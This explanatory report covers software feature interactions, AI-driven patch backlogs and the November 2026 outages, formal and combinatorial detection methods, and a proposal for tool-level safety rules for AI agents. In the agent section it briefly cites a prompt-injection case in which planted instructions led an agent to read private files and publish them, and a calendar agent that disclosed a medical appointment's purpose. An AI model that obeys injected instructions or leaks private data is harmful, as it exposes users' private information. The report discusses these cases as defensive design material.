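AI can also disrupt an old system without acting on it. A model can find security flaws in old software, or write new code for it, faster than people can test and release the resulting changes. The changes then pile up and reach the live system together, in combinations nobody has tried. In November 2026, banks, technology companies and agencies had a week of outages. The best-documented ones were not caused by hurried security fixes, although a US senator and several other people in government linked the week's outages to such fixes. The organizations behind the other outages have published very little.

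### More fixes than staff can test

Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, cites Wall Street Journal figures on the size of the problem. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, a record. A year earlier it had fixed about 170. The pressure on an institution builds up in stages:

1. A model examines old code and finds flaws that people had missed for years.
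2. The software's maker publishes fixes. This also tells attackers where the flaws are, and they have similar models to help exploit them.
3. Each institution has to check that the fixes work with its own systems, including any customizations.
4. The checks take longer than finding the flaws did, so the institution either shortens them or releases many fixes at once.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that staff don't always have time to test every update fully because there are so many and attackers can exploit flaws that are already known. Hiring only partly helps, though Forlini notes that Bank of America took on 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, also said that whoever approves a patch sees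 the recommendation, "not the systems it touches".

Some flaws also force many institutions to change their systems at the same time. Adam Segal's *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that researchers using AI tools had recently found major bugs in PHP and Java, which thousands of businesses and governments use. A bank may then be changing its payment system in the same week as the banks it exchanges payments with, and none of them can test its changes against everyone else's.

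The same backlog can form when AI writes the changes. A team that used to finish five changes a week might now finish 50. If its testers can still examine only five properly, the team must delay the other 45 or release them with less testing.

### The arithmetic of simultaneous changes

Suppose a pensions office calculates its payments overnight with a program that takes 20 minutes. The program logs in once, and the login lasts eight hours. One security fix shortens every login to 30 minutes, which makes a stolen one less useful. Another makes the program check each record for tampering, which lengthens the run to 50 minutes. Either fix works alone, because a 20-minute run fits within a 30-minute login and a 50-minute run fits within an eight-hour one. With both, the system logs the program out partway through, and some pensioners don't get paid.

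If each fix counts as a feature, this meets the strict definition of a feature interaction. Testing the fixes one at a time would not reveal the problem. With k changes in one release, the number of pairs that could clash is

k(k − 1)/2

Ten changes make 45 pairs and 100 changes make 4,950, which is 110 times as many. The table below is based on the illustrative assumptions that one pair in 1,000 clashes and that the pairs are independent.

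| Changes released together | Pairs | Expected clashes | Chance of at least one clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.045 | 4% |
| 30 | 435 | 0.435 | 35% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4.95 | 99% |

By the same formula, going from 170 fixes to 1,400 would multiply the pairs by about 68, from 14,365 to 979,300, so the work of testing them would also grow much faster than the number of fixes. The number of pairs greatly overstates the danger from Microsoft's updates, though, because the fixes cover many products, no customer runs all of them, and two fixes can clash only if they affect something in common, such as the length of a login. Most of Griffeth's pairs of telephone features interacted, but those features all had to share the same line and the same few buttons. Security fixes probably clash far less often.

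If staff released the 100 changes in ten batches of ten, they could test each batch on a system that already contained the earlier ones. If something broke, they would have ten new changes to suspect instead of 100. The total number of pairs would stay the same, since all 100 changes would still end up in the system.

Changes can also cause trouble without clashing. Installing a fix often means restarting a server, which does no work while it restarts. If ten servers each run at 60% of capacity and staff restart two of them, the other eight run at 75%. If staff restart five at once, the remaining five would have to run at 120%, and the service fails even if every fix is perfect. This risk depends on how many servers are out at once, not on the number of pairs of changes.

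### Microsoft's gateway

Microsoft has published by far the fullest account of any of the November outages apart from the air traffic ground stop. On 12 November most users of Exchange Online, its email service, lost access to their mailboxes, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours. The failure began in the gateway, a large group of servers that pass traffic between users and many Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 15 November, gives this sequence:

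1. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix written specifically for the gateway servers. The fix had a defect. Under heavy load, parts of a Windows process held one another up while waiting for the same lock, a device that makes them take turns. This used up the server's processor and memory.
2. Microsoft installed the fix gradually over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.
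3. At 1:07 a.m. UTC on 12 November, an automated system moved traffic from Teams, the chat and meetings service, onto the gateway that also handles Exchange Online. Microsoft regards such moves as normal.
4. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service at the time. If the remaining servers shared the load evenly, each had about 16% more to do.
5. At 4:20 p.m. UTC, during the busiest part of the American working day, the outage began. As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's systems sent their users to healthy servers, which then met the same defect. At the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

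Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate problem had disabled them. When servers came back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again, so the outage outlasted its original trigger. The 1990 AT&T outage also sustained itself this way.

Microsoft's laboratory tests missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores, or processing units, and competition for the lock gets worse with more cores. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said the company's usual methods for undoing a change could not quickly remove one that was several months old (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Engineers had to write a new update, take groups of servers out of service to install it, and bring them back gradually.

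The final report replaced this account on 20 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, and changed one detail. The first version had blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue the day before, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. It also says that the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the North American peak together triggered the defect. Microsoft maintains that its servers would have coped with all three without the defect.

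On that account, the outage began with an ordinary fault in the July fix, which failed under loads the gateway was supposed to handle. The outage only weakly supports the theory of rushed patches, because Microsoft had tested the fix and released it slowly, and its explanation of the cause does not involve AI. If the planned maintenance included security patching, the rush could have contributed by removing capacity, but that is speculation. A faster flow of changes would still make a fault like this harder to trace, because after three months at October's rate, engineers would have thousands of more recent fixes to rule out first.

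### Chase, Apple and the NSA

The other organizations gave much shorter explanations. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reported the bank's statement, and CBS News' *Apple says some services remain disrupted after outages caused by internal update* reported Apple's. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, published its own.

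| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online accounts and some payments involving other banks | "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" | Joe Evangelisti, the bank's spokesman |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music, iCloud and other services | "an internal update" | Apple |
| 17 November | NSA | NSANet, its internal classified network | "scheduled routine maintenance" | The NSA |

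Evangelisti's statement leaves open how the bug got there. It could have been introduced by a patch installed that weekend or by a programmer 20 years earlier. Apple blamed a change without describing its purpose.

Reports also differ on how many banks had outages. Forlini lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo alongside Chase. Bussewitz and Sweet found that the trouble centred on Chase and on people at other banks trying to make payments to or from it, and that Bank of America's own services were working. Evangelisti also said that other banks were affected only in transactions with Chase. The operator of Zelle, the payment network that the large American banks share, reported that the network was fully operational. Customers may well blame their own bank when a payment to a Chase account stalls, which could explain Forlini's longer list. If so, the reported outages were mostly a single outage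 at Chase.

### Four explanations

The claim that AI was indirectly responsible comes mainly from Congress. According to Stanciuc, three people familiar with private talks told the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed rushed fixes to flaws that AI had found. The fixes had temporarily "overwhelmed" the systems. A congressional official told the newspaper that institutions were trying to install many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for". If that description is accurate, it fits overloading better than a clash between two particular fixes.

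A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that badly implemented patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the banking outages. Warner was more careful in his own statement, calling his assessment preliminary and saying the incidents needed further investigation. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) points out that the statement named no affected systems, gave no technical findings and established no common cause. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, goes well beyond the evidence, since neither the banks nor the NSA have publicly admitted this. Warner's office and the newspaper's sources may be drawing on the same private briefings, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

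Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave two accounts of the outages in two days. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that on 17 November he told CNBC that many organizations were patching legacy systems with known vulnerabilities, and that such work sometimes causes failures. The next day he told a House committee that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The same article quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, as saying the outages were "different in their causation".

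Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, offered a third explanation, that new technology was going "on top of really old computer systems" and overwhelming them. His explanation fits the air traffic ground stop fairly well, at least by the contractor's account, but Microsoft's defect was worst on its newest machines.

Clayton and Rubio, who say the failures were separate, and Warner, who points to the pressure behind them, could both be right, because a rush to patch could cause several outages with different technical faults. The NSA's account is harder to reconcile with the one from Congress. Installing security fixes is a normal part of maintenance, but "scheduled" and "routine" suggest that the work wasn't rushed.

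Several outside experts thought the public evidence was too limited to decide. Segal thought it suggested unconnected events with different technical causes, and treated the role of AI-found flaws as speculation. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, was more confident and blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages, though his company sells security products and benefits from concern about flaws.

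The patching explanation is also most popular for the outages with the least public detail, which should lower confidence in it. Investigators have described only two of the outages at length. Microsoft's goes back to a fix from July, and the ground stop followed a router installation. The banks and the NSA may have had good reasons to tell Congress more than they told the public. But until one of them names the change that failed and says whether staff had shortened its testing, outsiders cannot tell a failure caused by haste from an ordinary bug.

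No one has shown that the week had unusually many outages for the number of changes being made. Large services fail every year, and after the ground stop reporters were looking for more outages. The number of failures per thousand changes, before and after the rise in AI-found flaws, would be better evidence than a list of well-known services that had outages.

### Is the disruption worth it?

Even if rushed fixes did cause some of the outages, releasing them quickly may still have been right. Steinhauer compares patching to repairing a cracked bridge, where closing the road is disruptive but a collapse would be worse. Steinhauer sees the present disruption as a phase companies have to go through, and hopes the number of fixes will peak and then fall as companies deal with the underlying problems.

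The argument is persuasive because a bank can usually restore a failed service within hours, but it cannot recall customers' records once thieves have copied them. Attackers' use of AI also makes waiting more dangerous. But the bridge comparison is incomplete, because engineers choose when to close a bridge and put up signs for a diversion, whereas an outage comes without warning. Waiting also often means leaving the flaw open for only a week while the fix is tested.

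The choice can be written as a comparison of expected losses. Let q be the chance that attackers exploit the flaw during the extra days of testing, and L the loss if they do. Let r be the amount by which testing would reduce the chance of an outage, and D the cost of that outage. Releasing the fix at once is better when

qL > rD

Suppose a break-in would cost a bank £50 million, an outage would cost £2 million, and testing a security fix for a week would lower the chance of an outage by 5 percentage points. Testing then saves £100,000 in outage costs on average. If the flaw is in a public website and has a 1% chance of being exploited that week, the delay costs £500,000 on average, so the bank should release the fix immediately. If an attacker would first have to get inside the bank's building, and the chance is only 0.01%, the delay costs £5,000 on average, so the bank should test first.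 These figures are invented, and real institutions know both probabilities only roughly.

The comparison also ignores that r depends on which other fixes are released at the same time. If only ten of 100 fixes are urgent, the bank can release those ten first, leaving 45 pairs that could clash instead of 4,950, and test the rest in the following weeks. If an institution treats all 100 as emergencies and releases them together, a clash between two of the less urgent fixes may force it to remove the urgent ones too.

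The peak Steinhauer hopes for may take a while to arrive. It depends on institutions removing flaws faster than they add them, and every fix, including Microsoft's July change, is new code that can add flaws.

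## How can interactions be found before deployment?

Two security fixes that clash over the length of a login could stop a pensions office from paying people, even though each fix passes its own tests. Engineers can look for such clashes before release by searching descriptions, models or tests of the features, which researchers call offline detection. Telephone researchers worked mostly on this approach, and Calder and colleagues counted roughly six papers on offline methods for every one on techniques that work while the features run. Offline methods found real conflicts, but mainly ones that somebody had described precisely enough for a program to detect.

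### Filtering

Most combinations of features are harmless, and thoroughly checking even one pair takes time. Filtering is a quick first pass that discards combinations unlikely to interact, so that engineers can concentrate on the rest. According to Calder and colleagues, filtering was the preferred approach by 2002 because many researchers accepted that automated tools could only guide an analysis that people would finish by hand.

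Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes (2005), in *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS*, filter telephone features without simulating a single call. Their program works from short descriptions with four parts. For call forwarding on busy, the parts are:

- preconditions: B subscribes to the feature, has chosen C to receive the calls, and is busy;
- trigger: A calls B;
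- results: the system redirects A, and A is now calling C;
- constraints: A, B and C are three different people.

The engineer also lists contradictions, such as a call being both connected and blocked. The program then compares every pair of descriptions using six rules. Four detect features that respond to the same trigger with different or contradictory results. The other two detect cases where one feature triggers another and their results contradict, or where two features keep triggering each other. Twenty descriptions need 2,400 checks (6 × 20 × 20), which is very little work for a computer.

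The screened call breaks one of these rules. Forwarding results in "A calls C", which is also the trigger for A's screening feature. Screening blocks that call, but forwarding requires it to go through, so the program flags the pair. The program can't determine whether a real switch would run the screening feature a second time, so Gorse and colleagues generate test calls from each flagged pair and run them on a detailed model of the system.

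Gorse and colleagues tried the method on nine features from the telephone company Mitel, and the filter flagged 43 possible conflicts. Six of the features had detailed models, and test calls revealed no real interactions among them. The researchers conclude that Mitel's designers knew about the conflicts and had already avoided them. That is plausible, but the trial did not show that the method can find mistakes designers have missed.

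One of the tests also shows why people still have to judge the results. A subscriber might forward all calls to one number and calls that arrive when the line is busy to another. The model always used the first setting, so the second had no effect. The designers could accept this behavior and discourage customers from buying both features, or they could change it.

A filter can also discard a pair that does interact. The short descriptions leave out details, and this filter compares only two features at a time. Gorse and colleagues note that no program can find every interaction among arbitrarily complex features. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* takes a more cautious approach, using criteria that every interaction must meet but some harmless combinations also meet. Its program flags all the potentially critical places, and people examine each one.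 The better choice depends on how much harm a missed interaction would do, so a pensions office should probably accept more false alarms than a telephone company.

Someone also has to be responsible for running the filter. *Comprehensive approach to service interaction handling* treats this work as part of integrating services, instead of leaving it to whoever creates each one. Extending this division to agents is an inference, but it would suit an institution that gets its ledger, MCP server and agent from three suppliers, because only the institution knows which versions and settings it has combined.

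### Three kinds of formal analysis

Formal methods describe features in a mathematical language, so that a program can reason about them. Calder and colleagues sort the telephone research into three approaches:

- **Properties only.** Engineers write what each feature must achieve as logical formulas, and a program checks whether the formulas contradict one another.
- **Behaviour only.** Engineers describe each feature as a machine with states and transitions. A program combines the machines and looks for general signs of trouble, such as a deadlock, in which nothing can proceed, or a state with two incompatible next steps.
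- **Properties and behaviour.** Engineers write both, and a program checks whether the combined machine still has the properties that each feature had alone.

The third approach applies the strict definition of a feature interaction. In *Detection of Feature Interactions in Intelligent Networks by Verification*, Bredereke (1996) similarly distinguishes methods that check two descriptions against each other from methods that need only one. Calder and colleagues suspect that the behaviour-only approach is better at finding interactions nobody predicted, because engineers don't have to say in advance what might go wrong. But a system can do the wrong thing without deadlock or ambiguity, as in the screened call example.

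### The screened call in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The formulas below are a simplified illustration, in which A's screening list contains C, B forwards all calls to C, and C's line is free. They use two statements about a call:

- arrive(A, B) means that a call made by A has reached B's line;
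- ring(A, C) means that a call made by A is ringing C's telephone.

The screening feature must satisfy P1, and the forwarding feature must satisfy P2:

P1: □ ¬ring(A, C)

P2: □ (arrive(A, B) → ◇ ring(A, C))

P1 means that A's calls never ring at C. P2 means that whenever a call from A reaches B's line, it later rings at C.

Suppose the base system takes each call to the number dialled and rings the telephone there. With screening alone, a call from A could ring at C only if A dialled C, and screening stops any such call. P1 therefore holds. With forwarding alone, every call that reaches B goes on to C, whose line is free, so P2 holds. With both features, the following can happen:

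1. A dials B.
2. Screening looks for B on A's list, does not find it, and lets the call through.
3. The call reaches B's line, so arrive(A, B) is true.
4. Forwarding sends the call on to C.
5. C's telephone rings, so ring(A, C) is true. This satisfies P2 and violates P1.

A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, would report this sequence as a counterexample. An engineer can replay it step by step to see where the features conflict.

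In the same example, a properties-only check finds the conflict only once the engineer adds ◇ arrive(A, B), the fact that A calls B at some point. Without it, P1 and P2 do not contradict each other, because both are true if A never calls B. A behaviour-only check for deadlock or ambiguity would probably find nothing, since screening has finished by step 3 and the system has exactly one thing to do at each step. It would catch the busy-line conflict, where call waiting and call forwarding both respond to the same event.

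A model checker can only test a system against the property it is given, so the wording of that property matters as much as the method. If the engineer had written that a call *dialled* to C must never ring there, the combined system would pass, because A dialled B.

Finding the conflict also doesn't resolve it. As long as A can call B, no arrangement of the two features satisfies both properties, so somebody has to weaken one. For example, the forwarding feature could promise only that the call will either ring at C or end with a refusal:

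□ (arrive(A, B) → ◇ (ring(A, C) ∨ refused(A)))

Larger systems can have too many states to check exhaustively. Six machines with ten states each can have up to a million combined states. Calder and colleagues found this problem in nearly all the methods that check properties against behaviour. Only a few could examine every state, and many tried only selected sequences.

### The benchmark and the contests

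Au and Atlee's tool could describe 15 of the 19 features in the Bellcore benchmark and found 11 of the benchmark's 23 interactions. The screened call was among those it missed. One weakness of testing against known interactions is that researchers can design a tool to find those particular ones.

In February 1998, the organisers of a feature interaction detection contest published ten features and gave contestants five months to analyse them with automated tools. They then added two features and allowed about two more weeks. Six contestants entered, according to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) explains that the contest covered only interactions between pairs of features, and only interactions already present in the requirements.

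The winning tool, Lutess, relied on random testing. *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (Du Bousquet, 1999) describes its three parts. A generator simulates four telephone users who lift receivers, dial and hang up at random but within physical limits, so nobody hangs up twice without lifting the receiver in between. A second program models the telephone system with its features. A third, the oracle, monitors both and reports whenever a feature's property does not hold. The team tested 78 combinations of one or two features, with around a million test cases for each.

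The tool Lutess reported 83 interactions. About three quarters of these were on the judges' list of valid interactions, 14 were invalid, and the published figures don't account for the few that remain. Lutess missed 19 interactions on the judges' list, so the figures imply that it found a little over three quarters of the list.

Du Bousquet traces both kinds of error mainly to the properties the team had written. One feature, Teen Line, blocks outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team took this to mean that nobody should be charged for a call in those hours without the code, a rule the judges had never intended. Because a call that the line forwards automatically also costs money, Lutess reported an interaction. The team also missed several conflicts with call waiting because none of its properties defined when a call ends. Hanging up ends a call under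 most features, but not always under call waiting, and the descriptions had not stated this explicitly.

Afterwards du Bousquet ran a model checker, Lesar, on 12 of the pairs. Lesar found six of the 12 interactions that Lutess had found in them. The other six were in four pairs for which Lesar ran out of memory or time. Even the simplest pairs had more than 2,000 states and 17,000 transitions. But when Lesar finished, it could prove that no violation was possible within the model, which random testing cannot do.

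Du Bousquet concludes that testing suits the problem better than model checking, but the evidence reflects the hardware of its time, a workstation with 128 megabytes of memory. A present-day laptop has over a hundred times as much and might well finish the four pairs that the workstation could not, though adding more features would exhaust its memory too.

The way the team combined features also affected which interactions Lutess found. One method gave one feature priority whenever both were active. The other gave neither priority and marked any clash between their messages as undefined, which revealed more interactions. For example, suppose A forwards calls to B and also has a caller display. When someone calls A, the call goes to B, but the caller's number still appears on A's telephone. If forwarding has priority, it suppresses the display and the test shows no conflict. Engineers who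 set priorities before testing may therefore miss the conflicts those priorities hide.

The second Feature Interaction Detection Contest, held in 2000, again supplied ten features and then two more, Call Transfer and Group Ringing, according to its second-phase instructions. The organisers now encouraged contestants to look for interactions among three features, a much larger task because 12 features make 66 pairs but 220 groups of three. They planned to judge each tool by how many features it could describe and how many valid interactions it found. Neither measure counts false alarms, which would matter a great deal to an institution whose staff had to investigate every report.

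Calder and colleagues say the two contests revealed unexpected interactions. Finding these is better evidence that a detection method works than finding interactions on a published list, although the contests covered only a dozen features, far fewer than the hundreds on a commercial telephone system.

### The review's verdict

Calder and colleagues were unimpressed by the published evidence overall. They argued that there was "insufficient evidence published to draw strong conclusions" about the 18 software engineering techniques listed in their survey. Four had trials on an industrial scale, nine had case studies and five had no reported experiments. Papers that proposed a complete development process for handling interactions reported no experimental results.

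Calder and colleagues judged formal methods more favourably. They thought these methods had greatly improved understanding of the problem, partly by forcing engineers to state assumptions they had left vague. But most of the published results only showed that a method could work, and researchers usually tested a few features whose interactions they already knew. One exception was Holzmann and Smith's use of the model checker SPIN to verify parts of a commercial product, Lucent's PathStar access server.

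The missing evidence does not mean that the methods failed, because telephone companies had commercial reasons to keep their methods private. Calder and colleagues assumed that some companies were using parts of this research. Their review is more than twenty years old, but one of its warnings still applies. A formal result is about a model, and it is useful only if engineers can relate the model back to the system in operation.

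### Starting from the harm

In the telephone methods, analysts list the features and search for conflicts among them. This is harder with an agent, which may call its tools in thousands of different orders. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method used in aviation and self-driving vehicles, analysts start with the harm instead. They look for ways that parts which each work could together cause a loss, then set limits on the whole system.

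In January 2026 Doshi and colleagues proposed adapting STPA to agents and enforcing the resulting limits on their tools. The analysis has five steps:

1. List the people the agent affects, directly or indirectly.
2. Write down what each of them values.
3. Turn each value into a loss.
4. Work out which behaviours of the system could cause each loss.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements that prevent them.

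They apply these steps to their calendar agent, whose email revealed the purpose of a medical appointment. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The other people at a meeting value prompt news of changes, so another loss is delay. The agent's emails about a change must therefore contain only the essential details of the event, with no private reasons unless the user has authorised them. The agent must also promptly tell the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

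The same steps might have helped with Harlow Paper, though this is an inference. The supplier wants to be paid, so the loss would be a payment to someone else. A clerk asked how that could happen might well mention changing the bank account and contact address together, which an engineer who read only the tool descriptions would have no reason to consider.

The analysis still depends on asking the right people and on what they can imagine. Doshi and colleagues left it to later work to measure how many risky interactions their process finds.

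### Two specifications and a set of labels

A program cannot check words such as "essential" and "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into two specifications:

- All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private. The user can confirm how private an item is, and every email must leave out data that is private to its recipient.
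- Every call that updates an event must be directly followed by one email to each attendee.

The first specification controls where information may go. It would also apply to a GitHub case the paper cites, in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing text are both normal uses of the tools, and the harm comes from private information passing from one to the other. The second specification controls the order of actions. A slightly weaker version, in the notation used for the screened call, would be □ (update(e) → ◇ email(e, p)) for every event e and every attendee p.

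Enforcing the first specification requires knowing which data is private and which tools can send it elsewhere. When Doshi and colleagues wrote their paper, the Model Context Protocol offered only a few optional annotations, which applications were advised not to trust. They propose compulsory labels covering at least what a tool can do, how confidential its data is, and whether its output is trustworthy. A rule can then block data labelled "private" from reaching a tool labelled "external write". If a label is "unsure", the system asks the user.

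The rules fall into four tiers:

| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses an action | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires an action | After each update, every attendee must get one email |
| Allowlist | Permits an action without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user first | Including private information in an email |

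A separate program would check each tool call before it ran, so a rule would hold whatever text the model produced. Doshi and colleagues prefer this check to a second language model acting as a guard, because a persistent attacker may need to fool that model only once.

Safety rules can also interact with each other. The paper suggests, as a conservative option, refusing to send any email after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list the events to find a clash, and the mustlist requires an email after the agent moves a meeting. Together, the two rules would leave attendees uninformed or stop the agent from moving meetings at all. Each rule makes sense alone, so institutions should check combinations of safety rules just as they check combinations of features.

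The labels raise a similar difficulty, because once a model has read the title of the medical appointment, anything it writes afterwards might derive from that title. A system that applies the first specification strictly must treat every later email as private and block it, and one that tries to judge which text the title influenced may be wrong. One of the paper's suggestions is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which avoids the problem here because the email doesn't need the title.

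### What the Alloy model established

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea with Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic that includes a program to search for counterexamples. Their model contains an agent's steps, its tools' functions and the labelled messages that pass between them. It defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that is not authorised to have it. Alloy checks every possible run up to a fixed length.

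Without the rules, Alloy quickly found runs in which private data reached an outside email, but it found none once the rules were added. It also confirmed that the rules didn't prevent leaks simply by blocking every action, which would make the agent useless. The agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants without a leak.

The test did not involve a language model, a real calendar or a real MCP server. Alloy examined only runs up to the chosen length, so it could have missed a leak that needed a longer run. The result also assumes that the labels are correct. If a server labels a medical appointment "public", the rules will let it through. The program that would intercept real tool calls was still only planned when the paper appeared. The Alloy model therefore shows that the rules can work together in principle, but not how often they would prevent harm in an office.

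### Systems without specifications

All of these methods require a description to work from, but when an agent is added to a legacy system, neither the old software nor the model seems to have one.

Telephone researchers faced the first half of this problem and sometimes worked out a description of the system by observing it. Calder and colleagues report that many formal specifications came from observations of software already in use. Tsang and Magill, for example, recorded how each feature behaved in an isolated network with no other feature active. An entire legacy system can be observed in the same way, as if it were one large feature.

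Observation might even reveal rules that no program contains. Suppose ten years of records show that clerks never changed a supplier's bank account and contact address on the same day. An engineer could propose this as a rule and ask the clerks whether it matters. But the records might also show that nobody changed an account on a Wednesday, simply because the clerk who did this work had Wednesdays off. Only the staff can explain which pattern protects the supplier. Yearly events, such as closing the annual accounts, may also be too rare to show any pattern.

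A description inferred from an agent's behaviour would go out of date sooner, because the model may act differently in the next run and the supplier may replace it next month.

It is more practical to specify only the boundary where the agent calls its tools. Engineers can then check that no permitted sequence of calls can cause the loss, without describing the model's reasoning. Du Bousquet's team treated telephone users in much the same way. It had no specification of what a person would do next, so its generator allowed any physically possible action. The comparison between agents and telephone users is an inference, but it means that part of the problem is older than language models.

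This works only if the engineers don't assume too much about the agent. Du Bousquet's team once used Lesar to prove a property that was false, because the team's description of the users had ruled out things they could do. A proof that a payment system is safe would be just as worthless if it assumed that the agent always reads a supplier's record before editing it. It is safer to assume that the agent may make any call its permissions allow, at any time and in any order.

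Under that assumption, broad permissions take a lot of work to analyse, which is one reason to give an agent few tools and a narrow task. Doshi and colleagues restrict their proposal to such agents because they think precise safety requirements are too hard to write for general-purpose agents. An accounts agent that can only read invoices and propose edits has far fewer possible sequences of actions to check than one that can also send emails and make payments.

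Some errors can't be detected from the agent's calls to the software. A rule could stop the agent from changing Harlow Paper's account and address in the same edit, so that the warning would still reach the real supplier. But no rule about the order of calls can catch a forged letter, because a genuine one would lead to the same edit.

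## Which interaction failures does testing miss?

An institution without a formal model of its software can still run the software on sample data and check the results. Such tests can reveal interactions that nobody predicted, but only if a test combines the conditions that cause them. Finding conflicts between settings can take surprisingly few tests, but failures that depend on timing, load or staff habits are much harder to catch.

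### Covering every pair

A system with n features, each of which can be on or off, has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three. With 50 features, that makes 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Each pair has four possible settings and each triple has eight, so there are 4,900 pair settings and 156,800 triple settings to test. Testing every configuration of the whole system would take 2⁵⁰ tests, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

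Testers need far fewer than 4,900 tests to cover the pairs, because a single run of the whole system tries one setting of all 1,225 pairs at once. A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of t settings appears at least once. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, give a small example with three switches and t = 2:

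| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of settings for those two features, so the four tests would trigger any clash between two features, but not a clash that needs all three on.

For pairs of on/off features, mathematicians know the smallest possible number of tests. By the formula in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, eight tests can cover up to 35 features and nine can cover up to 56, so 50 features need nine. The tests can be built like this:

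1. Switch every feature off in the first test.
2. Give each feature a different set of five of the remaining eight tests, and switch it on in those. There are 56 ways to choose five tests from eight, which is enough for 50 features.
3. Check any two features. Both are off in the first test. Their sets differ but have the same size, so each feature is on in some test where the other is off. Two sets of five drawn from eight tests must also overlap, so both features are on together at least once.

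The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t settings grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of settings and v is the number of values each can take. Adding settings therefore requires few extra tests, but raising t requires many. Ten on/off settings need only 13 tests to cover every triple, compared with 1,024 to cover every configuration. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that covering every group of four among 20 settings with ten values each might take 20,000 tests.

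### How many conditions does a failure need?

A t-way fault appears only when t particular conditions occur together. For example, a router that fails only when it handles a certain protocol in heavy traffic has a two-way fault. Starting in 1999, NIST researchers reviewed records of software failures and counted the conditions each failure required. The table, from the guide by Kuhn and colleagues, gives the percentage of failures that required at most the number of conditions shown at the top of each column.

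| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers planted the errors in the collision avoidance software, while the other errors arose naturally. Testing every pair would have caught nearly all the medical device faults but only about half of the planted ones. NIST now holds, in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, though covering those combinations cannot guarantee that testers find every defect.

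The medical figures come from products that manufacturers had sold and then recalled. If 97% of the flaws in them would have shown up in tests of every pair, the manufacturers had apparently not run such tests. Some failures that escape testing are therefore quite simple. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a numerical conversion failed in its software. The failure required only a higher horizontal velocity than the older Ariane 4 had reached.

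The counts also probably make failures look simpler than they are, because only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail for the researchers to count the conditions. A failure that needs seven conditions is hard to reproduce and explain, so it is more likely to be among the other 233. However, some of the high counts for the browser and server may be too high, because the researchers assumed that more conditions were necessary when a report was unclear.

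Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that the counts are low because programs contain few decisions that depend on many variables at once. In 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 98% on three or fewer. Any part of the text in a language model's context may affect its next action, which is not determined by branching statements like these. So there is little reason to assume that six conditions are enough for an agent, though this is an inference.

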